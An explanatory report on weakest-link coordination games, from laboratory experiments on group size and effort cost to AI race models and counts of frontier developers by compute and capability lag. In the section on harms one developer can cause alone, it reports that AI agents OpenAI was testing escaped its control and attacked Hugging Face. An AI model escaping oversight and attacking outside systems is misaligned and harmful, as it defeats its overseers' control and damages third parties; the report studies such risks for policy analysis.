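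As a harder test, Goeree and Holt used the same 7.4 cents to predict a different game. They ran two sessions in which twelve students played in random groups of three. They predicted an average effort of 154 at a cost of 1/10, where nc was 0.3, and 129 at a cost of 1/2, where nc was 1.5. Both sessions started at about the same level. Effort in the high-cost session fell and ended quite close to the prediction. Effort in the low-cost session rose, and from round seven on everyone chose the upper limit of 170, although the theory predicts that some noise would remain.

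These results are good evidence that effort cost matters and that three people can do very well when it is low. They are weaker evidence about group size by itself, because no pairs played at the same cost as the groups of three. The logit equation predicts that pairs at a cost of 1/2 would average 140, so adding a third player should lower effort by about 11. Goeree and Holt did not test this directly, and they ran only one session of three-player groups at each cost.

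### Learning from the last round

Crawford puts more weight on how people adjust from round to round. He first compared the Texas A&M results with evolutionary stability, an idea from the biologist John Maynard Smith. A common behavior is evolutionarily stable if a few individuals who behave differently would do worse than the rest.

Suppose sixteen people all choose an effort of 7 and earn $1.30 each, and then one of them drops to 6. That person now earns $1.20, but the other fifteen earn only $1.10. If people copy whoever is doing best, lower efforts will spread until everyone reaches 1. In a large population that plays in random pairs, someone who drops to 6 also earns $1.20, but this harms only one partner, and nearly everyone else still earns $1.30. People then have no reason to copy the lower effort, and any common level can last. Crawford found that predictions of this kind matched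 the experiments surprisingly well, but he thought a full explanation would have to allow for the differences between human learning and evolution.

In the learning models he later developed, players start with different efforts, and each then moves part of the way towards the latest group minimum. Their choices also vary for personal reasons, but less and less as they gain experience. Group size matters because the lowest of many varied choices is usually lower than the lowest of a few. If efforts follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the minimum averages about 4.2 in a pair, 3.1 in a group of six and 2.4 in a group of sixteen. The larger group therefore adjusts towards a lower number, and any remaining variation pulls the next minimum lower still. Roberto Weber later extended this model to groups that grow.

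First-round choices support this account because they vary little with group size, even though the best choice falls as the group grows. Cartwright calculates that if c is 0.5 and you expect the others to choose as an average first-round player does, your best effort is 5 in a pair, 3 in a group of three or four, and 1 in larger groups.

The effect of effort cost is harder for this kind of model to explain. Matching the minimum is the best reply whenever the effort cost c is between 0 and 1, so players who only move towards the latest minimum should follow the same path at a cost of 1/4 as at 3/4. Goeree and Holt's students started at about the same effort under both costs but then moved in opposite directions. A learning model can allow for this by adding an upward or downward drift, but the researcher then has to estimate the drift from the results, whereas in the logit model the direction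 follows from the payoffs.

### How long high effort survives

Riechmann (2005), in *Dynamic Behavior in Minimum Effort Coordination Games*, looks at which outcome would last longest if people made occasional mistakes. Players normally choose the group's last minimum effort, but each has a small probability of picking an effort at random. An outcome is stochastically stable if the group spends almost all its time there in the long run as mistakes become extremely rare.

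The lowest effort is the only stochastically stable outcome at every group size, because one player's mistake is enough to lower the minimum, and everyone then follows. The minimum rises only if all the players happen to pick a higher effort in the same round. Stochastic stability therefore predicts the lowest effort even for pairs, which is plainly wrong.

Riechmann therefore also calculated a group's "stickiness", the probability that it stays at its current level for one more round. If each player has a 10% chance of picking at random from seven equally likely levels, a player at 7 has about a 91% chance of staying there, and the group stays at 7 only if every player does.

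| Group size | Chance of staying at 7 for another round | Average number of rounds at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 6.2 |
| 7 | 53% | 2.1 |
| 16 | 24% | 1.3 |

This model gives a clear reason why high effort is more fragile in large groups, but it does not explain how pairs reach 7, since both members would have to jump there by chance. It also leaves out effort cost, so it cannot explain the difference between Goeree and Holt's two sets of sessions. Nor do people in the model expect mistakes and lower their effort in advance.

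### Doubt about payoffs

Players might also choose a low effort because they do not know what the others want. Another player might find effort unusually hard or care less about the shared result. Asheim and Yoo (2007), in *Coordinating under incomplete information*, tested whether a little of this uncertainty could explain the experimental results. In their model, each player knows how much they value the shared result but not how much the others do, and each player's value is random and independent of the others'.

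The game always has a worst equilibrium, in which no one makes any effort, and a best one, which every player prefers whatever their own value. As the differences between players shrink, the range of possible payoffs approaches what it would be if everyone knew everything. This has been proved for any number of players, so small doubts about what others want do not push a large group towards the worst equilibrium.

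A player who values the shared result slightly less than the rest of the group still does best by staying close to the others' effort, and everyone can work this out. In the logit model, by contrast, players make mistakes, and a player may choose a low effort for no good reason. Both kinds of doubt can be described as uncertainty about other people, and economists have sometimes treated the noise in their models as standing for either one, which Asheim and Yoo warn against.

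Their result depends on the differences being small and unrelated. In global games, another family of models, each player's information about the payoffs is a clue to what the others know, so a little uncertainty can be enough to select one equilibrium. Large differences matter too, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who doesn't find high effort worthwhile. Li (2023), in *Coordinating with Incomplete Information*, also expects private information to reduce effort at first, but to make little difference once players settle into an equilibrium.

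AI developers can't be sure how much their rivals value safety or whether one of them will make a serious mistake. Small doubts about rivals' values need not rule out cooperation, even among many developers. But the chance that at least one developer will make a serious mistake grows with their number, however well they understand one another's aims.

### Fixed partners and past success

The nc rule and the logit model fail most clearly for pairs who keep the same partner. Yi reports that the logit model predicts an effort of about 4 for pairs in the Texas A&M game. The median effort was fairly close to this, at 5, when partners changed, but most people reached 7 when they kept the same partner.

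The logit model treats each round as a separate game, so it cannot include the value of teaching a partner to expect high effort. Crawford concludes that only the fixed pairs in these experiments seemed to try to influence what others would do later. The other players used past rounds mainly to predict what would happen next.

The information players received may also have helped the pairs. Each player saw only the lower of the two efforts. If that was your own number, you knew your partner had chosen at least as much. Trying one step higher would gain you 10 cents if your partner was already above you, and cost you 10 cents if not. In a group of sixteen, the same step pays only if all fifteen others are above you, and several of them may well be at the minimum with you.

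Larger groups also sometimes do better than the rule predicts. The groups of six in Copenhagen had an nc of about 3, but they frequently reached the highest effort. Romero (2011), in *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, deliberately produced a similar result by varying the groups' earlier experience. In his experiment, students at Purdue University played in fixed groups of four for 60 rounds, with only two effort levels, while the effort cost gradually rose and fell.

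At a cost of 0.5, nc was 2, so the rule favours low effort. When the cost had started low and risen to 0.5, everyone in the group chose high effort 85% of the time. When it had started high and fallen to 0.5, this happened only 13% of the time. For the groups that started high, the cost then fell further and rose back to 0.5, and this time everyone chose high effort 69% of the time. The payoffs and group size were the same in all three cases.

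The tipping points in the worked example suggest why. When two equilibria exist, a group already at the higher one can stay there even if a new group would probably fall to the lower one. Romero shows that larger groups can have two equilibria at higher levels of noise. If people are equally prone to error in small and large groups, past success and failure should matter more in large ones.

The predicted effect of size also depends on how the penalty for wasted effort grows. In the standard game, each extra step above the minimum adds the same penalty. Yi studied a game in which the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the minimum and players can change their effort by any amount. Going slightly above the others then adds almost no penalty, while a slightly higher minimum still brings a real gain. As noise disappears, the logit equilibrium in this game approaches the highest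 effort for any number of players. Small steps may therefore be safer than large ones even in a big group, but Yi's comparison with experiments gives reason for caution. In a related game where the middle effort set the result and players had seven levels to choose from, groups of nine stayed at the middle effort of their first round instead of climbing to the highest level.

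## Is AI safety set by the least careful developer?

One careless developer is enough to harm everyone for some AI risks, though for others the rest of the industry can limit the damage. A careless developer can also push its rivals to become less careful. Researchers disagree about how much a developer gains by racing while the others hold back, and therefore about whether trust between developers would solve this.

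### How separate efforts combine

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described three ways that individual efforts can combine into a shared result. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with the defence of a city, which may depend on the total work of the wall's builders, on the lowest stretch of the wall (the weakest link), or, if the city has several walls, on only the highest one (the best shot).

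In Varian's model, each person weighs the value of a working system against the cost of their effort. When efforts add up, the person with the most to gain relative to their costs does all the work, and the others free-ride. In the weakest-link case, the person with the least to gain relative to their costs limits what the group can achieve. Adding people with varied costs therefore makes the system more reliable when efforts add up, but less reliable when it depends on the weakest link. Varian, like Hirshleifer, expects a weakest-link group to settle on its best equilibrium, but most large groups in laboratory experiments do not.

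Many real cases lie between a sum and a weakest link. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, suggests ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. Equal weights produce a sum, and weighting only the smallest contribution produces a weakest link. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, study a similar "weaker link" case, in which extra effort does more good when it comes from someone who contributes little.

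Suppose five developers each put in a safety effort of 9 and a sixth puts in 1. One weaker-link formula, the harmonic mean, gives a shared result of 3.9. If the careless developer raises its effort from 1 to 2, the result rises to 5.7. If a careful one raises its effort from 9 to 10, the result rises by only 0.03. With a strict weakest link, the careful developer's extra effort would not change the result.

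Cornes and Hartley show that a weaker-link game normally has only one equilibrium, so the players don't have to choose among several. But that equilibrium need not be a good one. As the game gets closer to a strict weakest-link game, its equilibrium does not generally approach the strict game's best equilibrium.

### Which harms can one developer cause alone?

A single developer can cause a loss of control that harms everyone if its AI system can spread beyond its own computers and do damage faster than others can respond. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats this harm as public because it threatens rivals as much as the developer itself. Capability matters as well as care, because others may be able to contain a system that is weak compared with their defences. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the danger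 depends on how far the most capable firm has moved ahead of safety research, so a careless firm that is far behind adds nothing to it. The main concern is then the least careful developer near the frontier.

An incident in July 2026 showed that one developer's failure can affect outsiders. AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The research institute METR found that roughly 700 autonomous agents had attacked the company over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

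Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, notes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warns that more capable agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe, and says that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The incident does not prove that OpenAI was the least careful developer, because a fairly careful developer can also be unlucky.

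The theft or release of a single dangerous model can be enough to cause serious harm, because nobody can reliably recall copies once they have spread. Good security at five developers does not help if a thief can take an equally dangerous model from the sixth. The harm may be smaller if others have already fixed the weaknesses that the model could exploit, or if the model adds little to what is publicly available.

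Someone who wants to misuse AI can go to a sixth developer after five refuse. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) points out that OpenAI could deal with every risk from its own systems and still not stop others from deploying dangerous ones. Misuse is easier to contain when the user also needs something that AI cannot supply, such as a rare material. Defence can even be a best-shot problem, in which one developer's success is enough. If one developer finds and shares a fix for a software flaw, the fix protects everyone who installs it.

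One developer cannot erode safety standards across the industry alone, because the others have to lower theirs too. A large rival that cuts back on testing puts more pressure on them than a small firm with few customers, so this is closer to a weaker-link problem than a strict weakest-link one. The others can contain the erosion by keeping their own standards, although they may lose business. According to the same study of OpenAI's framework for severe risks, the framework accounts for competition in a way that could make OpenAI more willing to deploy dangerous capabilities.

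### Adding up accident risks

Suppose six developers could each cause a disaster by accident. Five are careful, and each has a 1% chance of doing so, while the sixth has a 10% chance. If the accidents are independent, the chance of no disaster is 0.99⁵ × 0.90, or about 86%, so the chance of at least one is about 14%.

| Change | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4% |
| The worst developer goes from 10% to 1% | 5.9% |
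| One careful developer goes from 1% to zero | 13.5% |
| All five careful developers go from 1% to zero | 10.0% |

Improving the worst developer helps far more than perfecting all five of the others, because that developer has the most risk to cut. But the risks roughly add up, so this isn't a strict weakest-link problem. Cutting one percentage point of risk does about the same good at any developer, and about a third of the expected accidents would still come from the careful ones.

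We also can't tell from the total whether there is a weakest link to fix. Six developers with a 2.5% risk each would also have a combined risk of about 14%, but cutting one developer's risk to 1% would only lower the total to about 13%.

Now suppose the accidents are not independent because all six developers use the same method, which causes a disaster if anyone's precautions fall below some unknown level. The five careful developers then fail only when the sixth does, so the combined risk is 10%. This is a strict weakest-link case, since bringing the worst developer's risk down to 1% cuts the total to 1%, while making a careful developer safer doesn't change it.

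### How a reckless developer can loosen everyone's restrictions

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, adds competition to a shared danger of this kind. Each player chooses how loosely to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point it causes a catastrophe for everyone. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest player. If there is no catastrophe, one player wins a prize, and a player with looseness x wins it with probability

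x^α ÷ (the sum of x^α over all players),

where α measures how much a technological edge matters. A catastrophe costs each player 1. Winning is worth π, which can differ between players, and losing safely is worth zero.

Suppose you are stricter than your loosest rival. Loosening your restrictions a little improves your chance of winning and adds no danger, because that rival has already set the danger for everyone. You therefore keep loosening until you match that rival. Every player reasons this way, so in any equilibrium without randomising, they all have the same restrictions and the reckless player has no edge, but the extra danger remains.

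Nobody gains by being stricter than the rest, so a common safety level is stable as long as nobody wants to be looser. The player who values winning most has the strongest reason to loosen, so if that player is content to stay at a given level, all the others are too. In this sense, the most reckless player determines which levels are stable.

The stable levels can be dangerous even when everyone fears a catastrophe much more than they want to win. Suppose there are two players, a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, and the risk of catastrophe rises in proportion to looseness. The lowest stable risk is 6.7% if α is 3, and 42% if α is 30, where a small edge nearly decides the contest.

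When α is 3, both players would be better off at a common risk of 2%, since each would still have an even chance of winning. But if one player then doubled its looseness, the risk would rise to only 4%, while that player's chance of winning a safe contest would rise from 50% to 89% and its expected payoff from 0.029 to 0.045. Above 6.7%, every common level of risk is stable, including the level with no restrictions. Two players stuck at 30% could come down to 6.7% if they trusted each other, but trust alone would not take them any lower.

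The result that everyone ends up equally loose depends on strong assumptions. Every player must value winning at least a little, because one that doesn't care about winning has no reason to loosen. The danger must also come from a shared threshold. If accidents were independent, a careful player that loosened would add risk of its own, and might stop before matching the most reckless player.

Polborn also assumes that loosening restrictions is free. If it cost money, players who cared much less about winning could stay stricter. In practice, a developer with loose restrictions might also lose customers who want a reliable product. Polborn finds that, under mild conditions, the risk is greatest with just two competitors, but this result depends on the same contest formula.

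### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

The main objection to treating the AI race as a stag hunt is that a developer may gain by racing even when all its rivals hold back. If so, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and assuring developers that their rivals will hold back will not solve it.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give an exact test for two countries racing to build AI that can do most human mental work. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If both go at the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe. The expected gain from accelerating alone, before that cost, is

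g = (0.5 − x) × (A − B).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if g is greater than c and a stag hunt if g is less than c. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, then g is 16.

| Your choice | Other country's choice | Your payoff if c = 10 | Your payoff if c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Holds back | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerate | Holds back | 66 | 51 |
| Accelerate | Accelerates | 50 | 35 |
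| Hold back | Accelerates | 34 | 19 |

When c is 10, you do better by accelerating, no matter what the other country does, but when c is 25, you do better by matching its choice.

In a stag hunt, holding back is worthwhile if the chance that the other country will hold back is at least g/c. With g at 16, the trust required is 64% when c is 25 and 10% when c is 160. It rises to 100% as c falls towards 16, and below 16 no amount of trust is enough. A modest change in the estimated danger can therefore turn one game into the other.

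The case for a prisoner's dilemma is strongest when being first brings a large and lasting advantage and much of the harm falls on other people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, notes that a developer that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a direct competitive disadvantage, while society at large gets the benefit. *The Tragedy of Productivity* also argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, but only if its payoffs meet certain conditions, including that each developer does better by racing whatever the others do. The two sides disagree about whether that condition holds.

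Katzke and Futerman argue that states face a stag hunt, because the military power that makes superintelligence worth racing for also makes a race so dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes rivals more likely to race and that its benefits may be smaller than supporters think.

In Katzke and Futerman's examples, the confidence a state needs in its rival's restraint before holding back depends heavily on the payoffs. They illustrate the stag hunt with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 each for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state needs only 11% confidence that its rival will hold back. They also imagine a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers these two outcomes equally bad,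 so it would build superintelligence unless it were more than 90% confident that China would hold back.

Roussel and colleagues' model can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Two states choose whether to race or pause, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control. For equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give a prisoner's dilemma if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt. Above that, each state pauses whatever the other does.

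In the model that Abraham and colleagues use, it is never best for a state to pause regardless of what its rival does, because if the rival is reckless, the damage is already done. Roussel and colleagues instead assume that the winner's care determines the risk, so a careful state still makes the world safer if it wins. They also find that a state that is far ahead may pause while the one behind gambles on catching up.

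A third possibility is that developers prefer a race to mutual restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, this happens when the danger is low, because both earn more by racing than by keeping pace with safety research. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and restraint are both equilibria. At high levels, restraint is still an equilibrium but an unconditional race is not.

The firms in this model lose only their future profits in a disaster, so a danger low enough for them to race could still be unacceptable to the public. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* defines "deadlock" as a game in which both players do better when neither cooperates. An agreement among developers would not solve a deadlock because none of them would want to make it, so someone else would have to change their incentives.

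### What evidence would settle it?

A mutual race is an equilibrium in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, so racing does not show which game developers are in. Public statements are not much better evidence, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its rivals to slow down. For example, Fudenberg and Koh note that after Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, the heads of other leading American AI companies soon voiced support.

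Willingness to sign an enforceable agreement would be stronger evidence against a deadlock. It would not distinguish a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma, since players in both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. The clearest test would be whether a developer races when it can verify that its rivals are holding back and nobody would punish it for racing. It would hold back in a stag hunt and race in a prisoner's dilemma.

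Secrecy makes this test hard to run. Fudenberg and Koh find that when rivals see a new model only after a delay, a firm can build a bigger lead before they respond, which can end restraint. Secretive companies that are racing might therefore hold back if they could see each other's work.

Researchers could also try to estimate the payoffs. They could measure how many customers a company loses when it delays a model for safety reasons and its rivals do not, and how long a technical lead usually lasts. They could also study how much an accident at one company harms the others, for instance through new regulation or lost public trust. A small loss from delay and a large shared harm from accidents would point to a stag hunt.

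Profits earned during the race also affect whether careful development is worthwhile. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the race last for many rounds, with each country keeping to one strategy throughout. Suppose c is 10, as in the prisoner's dilemma above, and there is a 90% chance in each round that nobody reaches the goal. If the other country develops carefully, doing the same is worthwhile as long as it earns at least 0.7 more per round than accelerating would. Evidence that customers pay more for reliable AI would therefore strengthen the case that the race is a stag hunt.

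The answer may also depend on the decision. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how AI models handle such dilemmas, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. A company might willingly adopt a testing standard once its rivals have, but still refuse to delay a model that would put it ahead.

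## How many players are there in the frontier AI race?

The frontier AI race has little more than two players measured by revenue, four or five measured by computing power, and more than twenty if every company that trains its own models is included. In a weakest-link game, the most useful number is how many actors could reach a dangerous capability soon after the first one does. That may be only two or three in the first month, but within a year it can be too many to count, because some developers release their models for anyone to download.

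### Counting players by their share

A simple count treats a giant and a start-up as equals. Economists often use an effective number instead, which weights each player by its size:

effective number = 1 ÷ (the sum of the squared shares).

Four developers with 25% shares have an effective number of 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the squared shares add up to 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, so the effective number is 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

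For AI, the best data cover computing power, or compute. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much compute five American labs used at the end of 2025, expressed as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Lab | Compute, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 0.081 |
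| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 0.038 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 0.026 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 0.010 |

The squared shares add up to 0.222, so the effective number of players is 4.5. Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's use is quite uncertain, ranging from 1.0 to 2.5 million, but even the top of that range would lower the effective number only to 4.1. The estimates also do not yet cover Chinese developers, which is a bigger gap in the data.

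Revenue is more concentrated. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earned together. The effective number for all eight firms would be about 2.4 if OpenAI and Anthropic earned equal amounts, and about 2.2 if one earned twice as much as the other. Adding Google and Meta would raise these figures, but their AI income is hard to separate from the rest of their business.

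Counting players by chip ownership gives a different list. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little because they rent from companies like these, so this count would leave out two of the leading developers.

We could also count the companies with the best models. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which makes three players if we weight them equally. But Gul also names 22 American and Chinese companies that make their own models, including the food-delivery company Meituan, and says dozens of Chinese companies produce competitive models.

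If the players are countries, there are at most two. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, which uses data up to August 2026, reports that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models. If the American share were 80%, for example, the effective number of players would be about 1.5.

### When a small share matters

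The formula works well for questions about market power, where a firm with 3% of sales has little influence on prices. In a weakest-link game, a developer with 3% of the compute may still be able to spoil the result for everyone. If a sixth developer with 3% of the compute joined the five labs in the table, the effective number would rise only from 4.5 to 4.8, but the other five would each depend on one more developer.

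The effective number can also fall without anyone leaving the race. If OpenAI alone doubled its compute, the figure would drop from 4.5 to about 3.6, even though the other four labs would be just as able to cause harm as before.

The Chinese developer Z.ai shows that a small company can build a highly capable model. It earned $105 million in 2025, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By the end of that year, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $9 billion a year. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, had hacking skills similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier.

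GLM-5.2 is also an open-weight model, which anyone can download, change and run on their own machines. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can remove the safeguards from such a model and that the developer can never withdraw it. A company with about a hundredth of Anthropic's revenue can therefore give a capability to thousands of other people.

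### Counting potential spoilers

A better count for a weakest-link game is the spoiler count, which is the number of actors able to reach a particular dangerous capability within a given time of the first developer to do so. One such capability is breaking into company networks without human help. Each actor counts as one, whatever its size. To estimate the spoiler count, we need to know how far the other developers are behind the leader.

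Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading labs, are very close. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview was better at turning known software flaws into working attacks, while GPT-5.5 did slightly better on a set of hacking puzzles. Google's position is a little less clear. Epoch AI judged in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) that Google DeepMind was behind the other two in coding by AI agents but still in the race.

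Most estimates place Chinese and open-weight models four to eight months behind the frontier. All the models named below are both Chinese and open-weight.

| Evaluator | Date | Model and ability | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models, overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
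| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of benchmark explains some of the variation. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, even unintentionally, so the longer lags may be more accurate.

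Other measures are harder to turn into a number of months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reported that the performance gap between the best Chinese and American models had fallen to a record low of about 3%. A gap of 3% in test scores could take a few weeks or most of a year to close, depending on how hard the remaining questions are.

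If future capabilities spread at similar speeds, the spoiler count might look roughly like this:

| Time since the first developer | Developers able to build it | Others able to run it without a developer's controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 or 3 | Anyone who steals it |
| 4 months | 3 to 5 | Possibly anyone who can rent enough computers |
| 8 months | 6 to 10 | Probably anyone who can rent enough computers |
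| 12 months | 10 to 20 | For some capabilities, anyone with a powerful home computer |

The first row includes Anthropic, OpenAI and perhaps Google. By four months, the best Chinese developer might have caught up in some areas, and Meta or SpaceXAI might have too. The eight-month figure adds DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and perhaps a few larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. The twelve-month figure is the least certain, because evaluators rarely test developers below the top few. Home computers are included because Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

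The relevant column depends on the danger. If the danger is training ever more capable systems that nobody can control, we should count developers, and there may be about ten within eight months. If the danger is people misusing a finished model, the number of developers matters only until one of them releases the model openly. After that, an agreement among ten developers would be too late to contain that capability, though it could still slow the next one.

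The number of players also depends on how reliably an actor must be able to carry out the dangerous task. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a new model from Moonshot, on a simulated attack against a company network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. By this measure, Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models, reaching step 17 on average compared with their 28.5.

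But Kimi K3 did finish the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released models had done so before, all of them closed, and the best of those succeeded six or seven times out of ten. An attacker who can try again does not need a reliable model, because ten independent attempts with a 10% chance of success each will succeed at least once 65% of the time. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this doesn't mean that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

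Past lags are an imperfect guide to future ones. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking ability, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had since narrowed, but it warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps of April 2026. A six-month lag also means a bigger difference in capability when progress is faster.

### What makes the number rise

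Falling costs let more people use a capability once it exists. UK AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long run of the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

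Stealing the leader's model can cut a developer's lag to almost nothing. Open release by the leader can do the same, though the leading labs have so far kept their best models closed. Publishing research methods reduces the lag less, since other developers still have to build the model.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, helps developers catch up. It takes much less compute than discovering the same abilities from scratch. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported in November that Chinese developers were using distillation more widely, and that this could undercut American limits on chip sales.

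New entrants can also appear with little warning. Gul notes that DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Meituan entered the race only in June 2026. Its model, LongCat 2.0, was trained entirely on Chinese chips and was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, by the end of that month. LongCat 2.0's popularity doesn't prove that it is capable, but a list of potential spoilers from early 2026 might well have left Meituan out.

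### What makes the number fall

The cost of staying at the frontier is rising quickly. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Few organisations can raise that much, so the number of developers able to reach a new capability first should fall. The number able to follow may fall much less, because imitation is cheaper.

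Companies can also leave the race by merging or by renting out their chips. When xAI became part of SpaceX in 2026, the number of frontier developers did not fall, because SpaceX had not been one before. But SpaceX then agreed to rent Anthropic the Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents. Moving that much compute from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December 2025 figures lowers the effective number from 4.5 to 4.2. This may overstate the change, because SpaceX is also building new capacity.

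American chip controls aim to keep Chinese developers short of compute, and the shortage is severe. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest, had about 81,000 H100 equivalents in November 2026. That is less than 5% of what OpenAI alone used eleven months earlier. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 in early 2028.

Huawei's chip production is limited partly by its supply of fast memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia a lead in total computing power of roughly 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Chinese developers will probably still be very short of domestic chips in 2028.

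Chinese developers' models are still only months behind, partly because they don't rely only on domestic chips. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot rents compute abroad and expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses that access entirely. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests the gap with competitors could reach nine months. If Chinese developers fell a full year behind, the eight-month spoiler count would drop from 6–10 developers to 3–5, and the later rows would change less.

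A slowdown by the leaders could increase the number of frontier developers again. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that we should ask what the gap would be if American labs slowed down. The answer depends on how much Chinese developers achieve independently and how much they rely on American models and chips. A developer six months behind when the leaders stop would catch up in six months if it kept its old pace, but would need a year if it slowed to half that pace without new American models to learn from.

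### Labs inside states

So far we have counted labs, but labs operate within states, which deal with one another. Five American labs competing for customers at home are five players, but they are a single player in negotiations with China if the American government can control them all.

Cooperation could be much easier with two players than with thirteen. Suppose five American and eight Chinese developers must all hold back, and holding back is worthwhile for each if the chance that all the others will do so is at least 60%. If they decide independently, each developer must be about 96% confident in each of the other twelve. If both governments can bind their own labs, each government needs to be only 60% confident that the other will keep its word.

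An agreement between governments reduces the number of players from thirteen to two only if each government can make disobedience rare among its labs. If each of the eight Chinese developers independently obeys its government with a probability of 93%, the chance that they all obey is 56%, which is too low. If the probability is 99%, the chance is 92%.

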